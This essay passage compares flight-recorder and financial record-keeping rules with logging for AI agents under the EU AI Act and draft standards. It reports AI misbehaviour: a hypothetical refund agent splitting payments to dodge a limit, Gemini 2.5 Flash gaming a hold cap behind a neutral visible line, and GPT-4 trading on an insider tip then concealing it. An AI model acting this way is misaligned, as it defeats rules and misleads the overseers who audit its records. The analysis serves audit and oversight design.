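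The data do not establish why the switches moved. The recorder stored their positions, but not who moved them. If a pilot did, he may have meant to, or he may have reached for the wrong control. The voice recording doesn't settle this either. A pilot would deny cutting off the fuel if he hadn't done it, if he had done it deliberately, or if he had done it without noticing. A pilot who had moved the switches himself could also have asked the other why he cut off the fuel. The preliminary report does not identify either speaker.

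A mechanical cause was also possible. In 2018 the FAA had warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and the 787's switches have a similar design. Air India did not carry out the suggested inspections because they were advisory. A disengaged lock would make it easier to knock a switch by accident, but it doesn't readily explain two switches moving a second apart. The records contained no reports of defects in this aircraft's switches since 2023.

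In February 2026 a pilot on another Air India 787 reported a fault in a fuel switch. Boeing examined the locking mechanism and found nothing abnormal, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026), but this provides little evidence about the switches on flight 171.

India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) has stressed that the preliminary report contains no conclusion. The bureau expected to have a draft of the final report in early October 2026. On 18 November, the government's lawyer told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for another two to three weeks (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). The bureau had not released the final report by then (Roy, *Air India crash probe nearing completion*).

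The published evidence is not enough to determine intent. The full recording may contain more than the two sentences the bureau has paraphrased, such as the sound of a switch or the tone of a voice. The NTSB has recommended cockpit cameras since 2000. A camera might have shown whose hand was on the switches, though perhaps not what he intended.

Similarly, a perfect action record for order 4417 would prove that the agent made both refunds, but not that it was trying to avoid the limit. If the agent denied this when asked, its denial would be about as reliable as the one in the cockpit.

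### Why investigators do not assign blame

The preliminary report opens by stating that the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, "not to apportion blame or liability". This principle comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Any proceedings to establish blame have to be separate from the investigation.

Investigators need pilots to speak freely in the cockpit and to answer questions honestly afterwards, and pilots are less likely to do either if a recording can end their careers. Thirty-seven commenters on the FAA's 25-hour proposal raised privacy concerns. Some feared that pilots would censor themselves, which is dangerous when one needs to tell the other that he is making a mistake. Others pointed out that a longer loop would capture earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

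Several rules limit how people may use the recordings. The NTSB may not release cockpit sound to the public, though it publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. The FAA may not use a recording to fine pilots or take action against their licences, but once it returns the recorder, it has no control over what the owner does with the sound. The FAA told worried pilots to raise this with their airlines, which offers little reassurance to pilots who mainly fear their employers.

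Another protection covers mistakes that don't cause a crash. In December 1974, a TWA aircraft descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, passes on safety warnings. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA removes the names, studies the report and publishes what others can learn from it. The FAA chose NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Reporting also brings some legal protection. If the FAA learns of a reported violation in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but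 it will normally waive the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and has no recent violations. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

The obvious objection to secrecy is that it protects the wrong people. After the Air India crash, the dead captain's father and other petitioners asked the Supreme Court for an independent inquiry, arguing that the preliminary report directed attention at the pilots without conclusive evidence. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that the bureau said the law imposed an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving the cockpit recording to the public or to any outside committee. The government also proposed to give the judges the draft final report in a sealed cover. The secrecy was meant to protect pilots, but it prevented the father from checking what investigators had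 implied about his son.

Defenders of the system reply that it protects certain records rather than the people involved. Police and courts can still use radar data, maintenance files and witnesses. Annex 13 requires states to keep cockpit audio from the public, but a designated authority may allow other uses of protected records if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. American courts can give the recording to the parties in a lawsuit, under a confidentiality order, if the parties could not otherwise have a fair trial.

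This reply works well for most accidents, where the same facts are available elsewhere. It is much weaker when the recording is the only evidence of what two dead pilots said to each other. The reader also has to trust the investigator more. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, but India's investigators and its aviation regulator both belong to the Ministry of Civil Aviation, and officers from the regulator helped at the crash site. If the regulator had made a mistake, outsiders would have reason to want someone else to review the recording too.

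A company running an AI agent has a reason to log less if every violation it logs can become evidence for a fine. A similar problem can arise in training. If a developer penalises a model for what its reasoning traces reveal, the model may learn to write more innocent-looking traces while behaving in the same way. These risks are one argument for giving some records to safety researchers who neither punish the company nor train the model, but they are a poor reason to hide the record of the agent's actions from a customer whose money is missing.

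### Recorders for robots and agents

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots that would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that the device would be critical to finding out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible. A later paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), describes a hypothetical accident in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while the care robot she lives with wanders about, apparently aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving. Without a record, nobody could tell whether it failed to detect the fall, or detected it but did not call.

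Some cars already have a limited version of a flight recorder. UN Regulation 157 requires vehicles with automated lane-keeping to record when the system is switched on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. After a collision, investigators can use these records to establish whether the person or the software was driving. *Agent Flight Recorder* applies the name to its tamper-evident log for software agents.

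Calling an agent's log a flight recorder suggests that it is more independent than it usually is. An aircraft's altitude reading comes from a sensor rather than the pilot, on equipment that a regulator has approved. An agent's log normally comes from its harness, and the agent itself writes the most informative parts, such as the text of an e-mail or the reason given for a refund. A bank statement is closer to a flight recorder than the agent's log, because it is produced independently of the agent.

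An auditor can also run an agent again, changing one fact at a time, which an accident investigator can't do with a flight crew. The Indian investigation of flight 171 included four simulation tests, but no simulator can reproduce what the two pilots were thinking. Suppose the customer on order 4417 had asked for $600 at the outset. The auditor replays the conversation 100 times, and the agent splits the payment in 70 of them. She then raises the limit to $700, and the agent pays a single $600 refund every time. That would be strong evidence that the agent splits payments because of the limit, whatever reason it gave in its compliance rationale.

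A replay test needs the exact model version, its instructions, the customer's messages and each tool's results. If the shop has deleted any of these, or the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor can only approximate the test. Models also vary from run to run, so the test can show what the agent tends to do but cannot prove why it made the second payment at 10:09. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

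The comparison with air crashes fails most seriously over discovery. People in Ahmedabad knew within minutes that an aircraft had crashed, and investigators reached the site the same day. They then spent more than a year studying less than a minute of flight. When an agent pays an improper refund, the customer is happy, the software reports success and the agent moves on to the next order, so there may be nothing to prompt an investigation. The Air Canada landing approach is a better comparison than any crash, because the recorder erased the evidence before the right people knew they needed it.

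Many airlines catch some unreported events by using software to search the recorded data from ordinary flights for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. A shop could similarly add up the refunds on each order every night, and it would find order 4417 by the next morning. But this works only for rules that software can check, so it would miss the message about the dentist on Mill Lane.

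## Records of trades and refused loans

Securities regulators already require something like the nightly refund check. An EU investment firm that trades by algorithm must run software that searches its orders for signs of market manipulation and raises alerts by the following trading day. The search is possible because the law prescribes what an order record contains, down to the format of the timestamp. None of the prescribed fields holds the reason for the order. By contrast, lenders in the United States must tell applicants why they were refused a loan, but have considerable freedom in how they work out the reasons.

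### What an order record contains

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016), known as RTS 6, is one of the regulatory technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. It covers firms that trade by algorithm. Those that use high-frequency techniques must record each order in a set format immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, applies this format only to the high-frequency part of a firm's business.

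RTS 22 covers the reports on completed trades that firms send to their regulator by the end of the next working day. The UK has the same rule. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires a firm to identify the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. The next article, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires the firm to also identify the person or algorithm that chose where to send the order.

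RTS 24, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) on order data, requires exchanges and other trading venues to keep their own records of orders. The records identify the client and the person or algorithm behind each decision, and give the time and sequence of every event. They must be available to regulators for five years.

In a constructed example, one firm places two orders for the same share within a second:

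| Field | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or sell | Buy | Sell |
| Quantity | 500 | 50,000 |
| Investment decision within firm | ALGO-31 | ALGO-31 |
| Execution within firm | ALGO-08 | Blank, because the order never executed |
| Submitted | 09:30:00.104220 | 09:30:00.350417 |
| Final event | Filled, 09:30:00.702655 | Cancelled by the firm, 09:30:00.711903 |

This could be spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing an order one intends to cancel. The large offer to sell may have pushed the price down far enough for the small purchase to go through, and the firm withdrew the offer nine milliseconds later. But an algorithm that wasn't designed to mislead anyone might also withdraw an offer once a purchase has changed its position. The record shows which algorithm made both decisions and exactly when, but it fits either explanation.

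US prosecutors had to prove intent in the case of Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose program placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the appeals court that upheld his conviction noted that about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, but only 0.08% of the large ones. The programmer also testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to "pump" the market. The evidence of his purpose came from a pattern across many orders and from someone who knew what the software was for. An AI agent's written instructions could provide evidence similar to the programmer's testimony, if the firm has kept them.

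The algorithm's code name is of little use unless the firm also knows which version was running on the day. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to log each material software change, including when it was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. This works well for software the firm controls, but a firm that rents a language model may not learn of every change, because suppliers can update hosted models without notice. "ALGO-31" could then make different decisions in June and July with no entry in the change log.

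RTS 6 also requires firms to compare their trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, because no one can confirm from a log alone that it is complete. Firms must do this in real time where those parties supply the information in real time.

### What American brokers must keep

In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order tickets and business communications for at least three years, and ledgers and daily records of trades for at least six. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. An order ticket shows the order's terms, the account, the times it was received and entered, and the people responsible, but not the reason for the order.

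Human traders' reasons are often recorded in their communications. A trader who buys for a client may have told a colleague why in an e-mail, and the rule requires that e-mail to be kept whether or not he thought of it as an explanation.

Since January 2023, brokers have had two ways to protect electronic records. They can store them in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate any altered or deleted record. The second option lets a firm use an ordinary database, but its software must capture every change. Neither method preserves a message that never entered the firm's system. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent by text and WhatsApp on personal phones.

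### Reasons for refusing a loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give its reasons or offer to provide them on request. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

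The official commentary on Regulation B also says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its relevance would puzzle the applicant. The lender does not have to list every factor, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

To see how a lender derives reasons from a score, take a constructed model with five factors and a pass mark of 200 points. An applicant scores 180. For each factor *i*, the lender calculates her shortfall:

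dᵢ = aᵢ − xᵢ

Here xᵢ is her score on the factor and aᵢ is the average score of a comparison group. The commentary allows at least two comparison groups: applicants who passed by a small margin, and all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 49 | 4 | 78 | 33 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 54 | 24 | 50 | 20 |
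| Length of residence | 20 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 31 | −4 | 36 | 1 |
| Income compared with debts | 50 | 30 | −20 | 35 | −15 |
| **Total** | **180** | **204** | **24** | **225** | **45** |

If the lender lists the two largest shortfalls, the first method gives card balances and length of residence, while the second gives missed payments and card balances. Only card balances appear on both lists, even though the applicant, the model and the refusal are the same. Both lists are accurate, but one method compares her with people who barely passed and the other with applicants in general. An auditor checking the list therefore needs to know which comparison the lender used.

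Even an accurate reason may tell the applicant little. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short or how long would have been enough. She cannot tell whether to wait six months or six years before applying again. For the refused phone contract, the EU's top court suggested showing how different data would have changed the result, and that kind of explanation would be more useful to her. The refund agent's "Under $500, so no approval required" also names a real factor but leaves out the fact a reader needs to judge the decision.

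More complex models make the calculation harder because they don't assign each factor a fixed number of points. For example, income might matter only for applicants with several recent loans. The lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed, often by changing the inputs and watching the score. Different methods can again produce different lists.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, addressed such models in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot excuse vague or missing reasons by saying its algorithm is complex. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot simply tick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or goods.

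The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular still stands before relying on it. The underlying duty does not depend on the circulars, because the Act requires specific reasons, and Regulation B and its commentary already required lenders to give the factors they actually used, with no exception for complicated software.

For consumer loans, lenders must keep the application, the information they used and the stated reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This once covered the two years that applicants had to sue, but Congress extended that limit to five years in 2010 and the retention period stayed the same. A lender can therefore lawfully delete the evidence almost three years before the deadline to sue, unless it knows of an investigation or a lawsuit. Lenders also don't have to keep the scoring model under this rule,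 and the score can't be recalculated without it.

### Six models trade with real money

Alpha Arena, a trading contest held in October and November 2025, produced order records with reasons attached. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how the company gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human intervention. Every two or three minutes, each model received market data and the state of its account, then returned an action with a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan. The trades took place on Hyperliquid, a public exchange where outsiders could confirm that they had happened.

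On 19 October Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet that bitcoin would rise. Nof1 published the justification and an extract from the data the model had received, so a reader can compare them:

| Claim in the justification | Data the model received |
|---|---|
| A momentum index, the RSI, stood at 62.5 | 62.558 |
| The price was "well above" its recent average | $107,982.50 against $107,776.85, a difference of 0.2% |
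| The four-hour RSI showed "recovery from oversold" | The lowest of the last ten readings was 35.8; traders usually use "oversold" for readings below 30 |
| Bitcoin was "breaking above" a range | The price had been higher, at $108,108, twelve minutes earlier |

The numbers are right, but the words around them are generous. An auditor can see this only because Nof1 kept the inputs.

The justification also omits the trade's most striking feature, its size. Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin exposure with an account worth $10,259. A risk manager would want to know why it chose that size, but Claude explained only why it expected the price to rise. The quantity and leverage fields show the size, so an auditor could detect a breach of an exposure limit from the action record even if the rationale never mentioned it.

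Claude then held the position through 443 consecutive evaluations, until the price reached its target and the trade closed automatically. The justification is blank in the one hold decision that Nof1 printed, which would be a poor record if a rule had required Claude to sell.

Nof1 also found that the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to their results. Qwen3 Max was routinely the most confident and GPT-5 the least. When the contest ended about a week later, ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported that Qwen3 Max finished first and GPT-5 last, as one would expect if confidence predicted success. Six models in one short season are too few to settle whether it does, and Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck.

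A side test by Nof1 is more relevant to compliance. Nof1 told a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that it could choose "hold" no more than three times in a row. The model could also issue a new trading plan, and had to write its thinking in a one-line field. Its internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then issued a new plan, wrote a neutral line in the visible field, and went back to holding.

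Gemini followed the wording of the cap but defeated its purpose, much as two $300 refunds may get around a $500 limit. The visible line would have misled an auditor, but simple software could find the odd pattern in the sequence of actions, which had a plan between every few holds. The internal reasoning was the most informative record, although a company that rents a model may never see it.

### The most detailed field and the least reliable

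*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys research on language models that trade and examines whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records each study kept. It concludes that the agent's own rationale is the most detailed account available and also the least reliable.

In one experiment, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. In most runs it used the tip, and it usually concealed this when reporting to its manager. The firmest instruction against illegal trading reduced its use of the tip to nearly zero but did not eliminate it. In another study, models classified financial data and explained which inputs had mattered, but their explanations did not match what had actually driven the answers. A lender could not safely copy such a model's explanation for refusing a loan into a letter to the applicant, because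 Regulation B requires the letter to state the factors actually used.

The survey also cites the gap between visible and internal reasoning in Alpha Arena, but that gap appeared in the side test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, not in any of the six live traders. The survey also did not measure how often each type of record is wrong. It ranks the records based on a handful of experiments and the general auditing principle that evidence from an independent source is more reliable than a party's account of itself. This is enough to show that a rationale can be false when it matters, but not how often rationales are false in ordinary trading.

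ReguSim, a simulation that Ren and colleagues review, recorded separately what an agent said, which order it attempted and whether the controls blocked that order. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not necessarily place compliant orders, so citing the right rule is weak evidence that an agent followed it.

The authors then coded each study for the records it kept, looking for five elements:

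- the inputs, with the time each arrived;
- the agent's reasoning;
- a link from the order to the intention or authority behind it;
- the version and settings of the model; and
- any human approval or intervention.

No study had more than three of the five. Reasoning was among the most common, while links from orders to intentions and records of human intervention were among the rarest. One person did the coding, often from summaries instead of full papers, and the paper calls its results provisional. The studies were research projects that didn't have to satisfy an auditor, so a bank's own systems may well record more.

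The survey uses a fictional trade as a running example to show what the missing records would add. On day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is positive. It orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 more on day 5. On day 9, a loss prompts a review.

| Record of the day 5 order | Contents | Source |
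|---|---|---|
| Input | The headline, with its feed and arrival time | The firm's log, which a reviewer can check against the original feed |
| Stored belief | "NVDA outlook positive", written on day 1 | The firm's log |
| Rationale | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence | The agent |
| Authority | Within a 3,000-share limit; approved by the head of the desk | The firm's log |
| Result | 800 of the 1,000 shares bought | The broker |

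A MiFID-style order record would identify the algorithm and the time of the purchase, but it would not lead a reviewer to the headline. The stored belief leads the reviewer to the headline, and from there to every other order that relied on it. The broker's record reveals a separate error. The agent believes it owns 3,000 shares but owns 2,800.

The rationale in this example is better than the survey's general verdict might suggest. The agent was mistaken but not dishonest, and a reviewer can see from the word "upgrade" which input to check. A short rationale that names its evidence can be useful even if nobody trusts it, provided the firm also keeps the evidence.

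Keeping the inputs also lets an auditor replay a decision, but the result may be inconclusive. Another study in the survey reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Small models almost always repeated their decisions but were right only 20% to 42% of the time. Frontier models repeated theirs between 50% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and task. If a single replay gives a different answer, the auditor cannot tell whether the model has changed or whether the same model has answered differently.

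In one design in the survey, the agent can only propose a trade in a fixed format, and separate software decides whether to allow it without relying on the agent's reasons. The software checks identity, limits and approvals, then issues a permit that works once and only for that trade. In tests with 36 attempts to obtain an unauthorised trade, an agent without this software accepted all 36, an agent with the rules in its instructions accepted 20, and this design accepted none. It also allowed all eight legitimate trades. The numbers are small and come from the designers' own test cases. The record proves that somebody authorised the trade, but not that the trade was sensible or that the agent had an honest purpose.

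### Which AI outputs count as records

The SEC and FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, have not written record-retention rules specifically for AI. A panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers reached this conclusion in July, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel, which the technology company Red Oak had assembled, also agreed that existing duties generally apply whether a person or a machine did the work.

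In its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act beyond the user's authority or intention, and it expects firms to test and monitor them and keep humans involved. It also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use. Keeping these records would fill two of the gaps in the trading studies, but a suggestion is weaker than a rule with a retention period. US banking regulators' guidance on managing model risk, issued in April 2026, expressly excludes generative and agentic AI.

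The dispute is therefore over how to apply old categories. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), three lawyers from Reed Smith discussed the question with Robert Cruz of Smarsh, which sells archiving services to financial firms. They thought some cases were fairly clear. If a customer talks to a broker's chatbot, FINRA treats the exchange as a communication with the public, and the firm should keep it. An output that serves as evidence of a compliance check may also be a record, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be.

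Internal agents are harder to classify. Craparo pointed out that firms ordinarily keep the final version of a document, but have to keep communications even when they are not final. A question to an internal chatbot could resemble a message to a colleague, which Rule 17a-4 may require the firm to keep for three years, or a Google search, which the firm may be free to delete at once.

Diana thought that most firms were accepting more risk than usual because their legal and compliance departments did not want to obstruct the use of AI. Some firms keep the material in their ordinary Microsoft 365 accounts for longer than normal, without moving it to an archive that nobody can alter. If a regulator later decides that it was a record, the firm still has it. This is a sensible compromise for a firm that fears losing evidence, but it does less to reassure an auditor who suspects the firm of changing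 it.

Firms have reasonable arguments for keeping less, since every stored prompt may contain a client's private details and a long archive gives opponents in a lawsuit more to search. Ren and colleagues still argue that firms should manage agents' records under the same policies as their books. They note that existing rules do not make clear whether prompts, retrieved material, changes to memory and reasoning count as records.

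The distinction between drafts and final documents doesn't work well for an agent. If a firm treats an order that a risk check rejected as a draft and deletes it, only the version that passed remains, as with the agent that rewrote its e-mail after a policy check.

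## Log retention under AI law and at AI companies

Unlike the American securities rules, the EU's AI Act explicitly covers AI logs. Companies must log the operation of certain AI systems and normally keep the logs for at least six months. The logging rules don't require them to record the reasons for an output.

### What the AI Act requires

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. They also include AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent probably belongs to neither group, so the shop could keep no logs without breaking the AI Act.

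The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the provider's current duties, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's.

| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
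| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration that the system meets EU rules | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the person affected, on request | None stated |

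Article 12 requires the log to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, or that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, that log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result, but it need not show why the system matched two faces.

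Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such features has nothing to describe. A recruitment system could log "application 2210, score 41, rejected" and plausibly satisfy all of these rules.

Providers must keep design and testing documentation for ten years, but may keep logs for as little as six months. Three years after a launch, a regulator can still read how the provider designed and tested the system, but the log of a particular rejection may be gone. Regulators can demand logs on a reasoned request, but only those the provider controls, and the provider may have none if the system runs on a customer's servers.

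Since July 2026 the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, has been able to order a company to retain any data the Office needs to assess compliance. This power covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the company may lawfully delete its logs after six months, and a retention order cannot recover deleted logs. The American rules on loan records leave a similar gap.

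### The new dates and the right to an explanation

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the logging and retention rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the delay largely to late technical standards and missing guidance.

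Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to log anything under the Act. For systems built on another company's language model, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

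Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to give reasons. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if a deployer relied on a high-risk Annex III system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her. She must also believe the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure systems are excluded, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. For example, the customer whose phone contract was refused could already rely on data protection law.

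The deployer owes an explanation only when somebody asks, so it writes one after the decision. Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant in January 2028 and she asks why in September. Article 86 sets no deadline for her request, but the company may have deleted the log in July. It would then have to reconstruct the decision from whatever else it had kept, and she would have little way to check the answer.

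Article 86 kept its original application date of 2 August 2026 because the new regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The remaining provisions that lawmakers did not postpone began to apply that day, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Still, Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classes Annex III systems as high-risk is one of the postponed rules. A company could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until that date. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Both readings fit the text, so a court may have to decide between them.

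### What the standards and drafts add

The Act gives little detail on what a log should contain, so companies will look to technical standards. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), was out for voting until February 2026, and the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June.

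The international standard's European counterpart is prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one links it to the AI Act, so that a company following the European standard can eventually be presumed to comply with the Act. The European standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026).

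CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. Its headings follow Article 12 closely. They cover events that indicate hazards, substantial modifications, and events for monitoring the system in use. Others cover storage, retention and privacy. No heading concerns the reasons for an output or the rule a system applied.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has drafts aimed specifically at agents. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format with 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome and a link to the previous entry in a hash chain. Applied to the second refund on order 4417, the format would give an auditor roughly this:

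| Question | What the log would hold |
|---|---|
| When, and by which agent? | The time, with the agent's identifier and version |
| What did it do? | It called the refund tool |
| Which order, and how much? | A fingerprint of the arguments |
| Did it work? | Success |
| Which rule applied? | An identifier for the rule, if the operator chose to record one |
| Why was it allowed? | A fingerprint of the reasoning, if the operator chose to record one |

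Sharif uses fingerprints to keep personal data out of the log, but they are poorly suited to checking a limit on the total refunded. If the order number and amount are the only arguments, two $300 refunds on one order have the same fingerprint, so an auditor might notice the repetition. But if the agent had refunded $290 and then $310, the fingerprints would differ and would not show that both refunds were for order 4417.

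Fingerprints of short entries also protect privacy less than they appear to. Anyone who knows the format can calculate the fingerprint of every plausible combination of order number and amount until one matches. With 10,000 orders and 50,000 possible amounts, an ordinary computer can try all 500 million combinations in minutes. An auditor could use the same method, but it would not work on a long e-mail or a paragraph of reasoning. For those she needs the original text. The draft does not require operators to keep that text, but if they do, it requires them to store it in a separate system. It recommends keeping the log for 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, but sets no period for the separate store.

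Other parts of the proposal would help an auditor more. The draft requires a high-risk system that moves money to write one record before the payment and recommends that it write another after, so that nobody mistakes permission to pay for proof of payment. For deployments with stronger identity checks, it also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log instead of the agent.

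When a company has to erase a log entry, it replaces the entry with a marker that records the original's time, the date of deletion and the reason. The marker also keeps the original's fingerprint so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. But a company could remove an embarrassing entry in the same way and give a privacy request as the reason. An auditor would see that an entry was missing, but would have to ask for the request itself to check the reason.

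The legal notes in Sharif's draft need checking. Sharif dated the draft 19 August 2026 but still wrote that the high-risk logging duty starts that month. Sharif also described ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the AI system life cycle.

An IETF working group has its own draft, known as AIMS. Zhao reports that it requires tamper-evident audit records with a minimum of seven fields. These include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum and still not show who received an e-mail. Neither draft creates a legal duty.

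### What AI companies keep

A business that pays for access to a language model has two possible sources of records, its own harness and the model company's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar terms for business customers in late 2025. Both companies revise their terms, so an auditor needs the version that was in force when the agent acted.

| | OpenAI, late 2025 | Anthropic, late 2025 |
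|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs sent through the API, by default | Up to 30 days in logs kept to detect abuse | Deleted within 30 days |
| Main reasons for keeping them longer | Legal duties, or features that store data for the customer | Legal duties, or up to two years if flagged for breaking the usage policy |
| Effect of a zero-retention contract | Keeps customers' content out of the abuse logs | Removes stored prompts and outputs, but safety-classifier results remain |
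| Reasoning traces | Summaries only | Summaries for the Claude 4 models |

The API is the connection through which a customer's software uses the model. If a shop using the API keeps no copy of its logs, the records behind a refund that looks suspicious five weeks later may already have been deleted. Consumer accounts have separate terms. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed training on them, and still for 30 days if they refused.

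The companies' enterprise audit logs are of limited use for this purpose because they mainly record administrative events, such as someone signing in, creating an access key or adding a user. They can help establish who changed an agent's permissions, but not whether a refund broke the rules. Both companies offer large customers a separate compliance interface for copying conversations into the customers' own archives, but a customer has to set this up before the conversations are deleted.

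Some agents' logs never reach the supplier's archive in full. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saved session transcripts on the user's own computer and by default deleted them after 30 days. The user could change that setting and edit or delete the files. A company that wants to audit its programmers' agents therefore has to collect the transcripts centrally.

A zero-retention contract removes most of the supplier's copy but still lets the customer log everything itself. This suits a hospital or law firm that doesn't want confidential text on someone else's servers. But if the shop deleted an awkward conversation from its own harness log, an auditor would have no supplier copy to compare the log with.

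Reasoning traces are harder to obtain, even for customers willing to pay. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it was hiding the raw traces partly because rivals could train their own models on them. The summaries it later offered are useful for following an agent's general approach, but they can omit details that matter to an auditor. A summary of the refund agent's reasoning might read "checked the refund limit and issued payment" and leave out a sentence about avoiding a manager. Both companies can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, for the customer's software to send back on the next turn. A customer could save the complete reasoning this way but could not read it.

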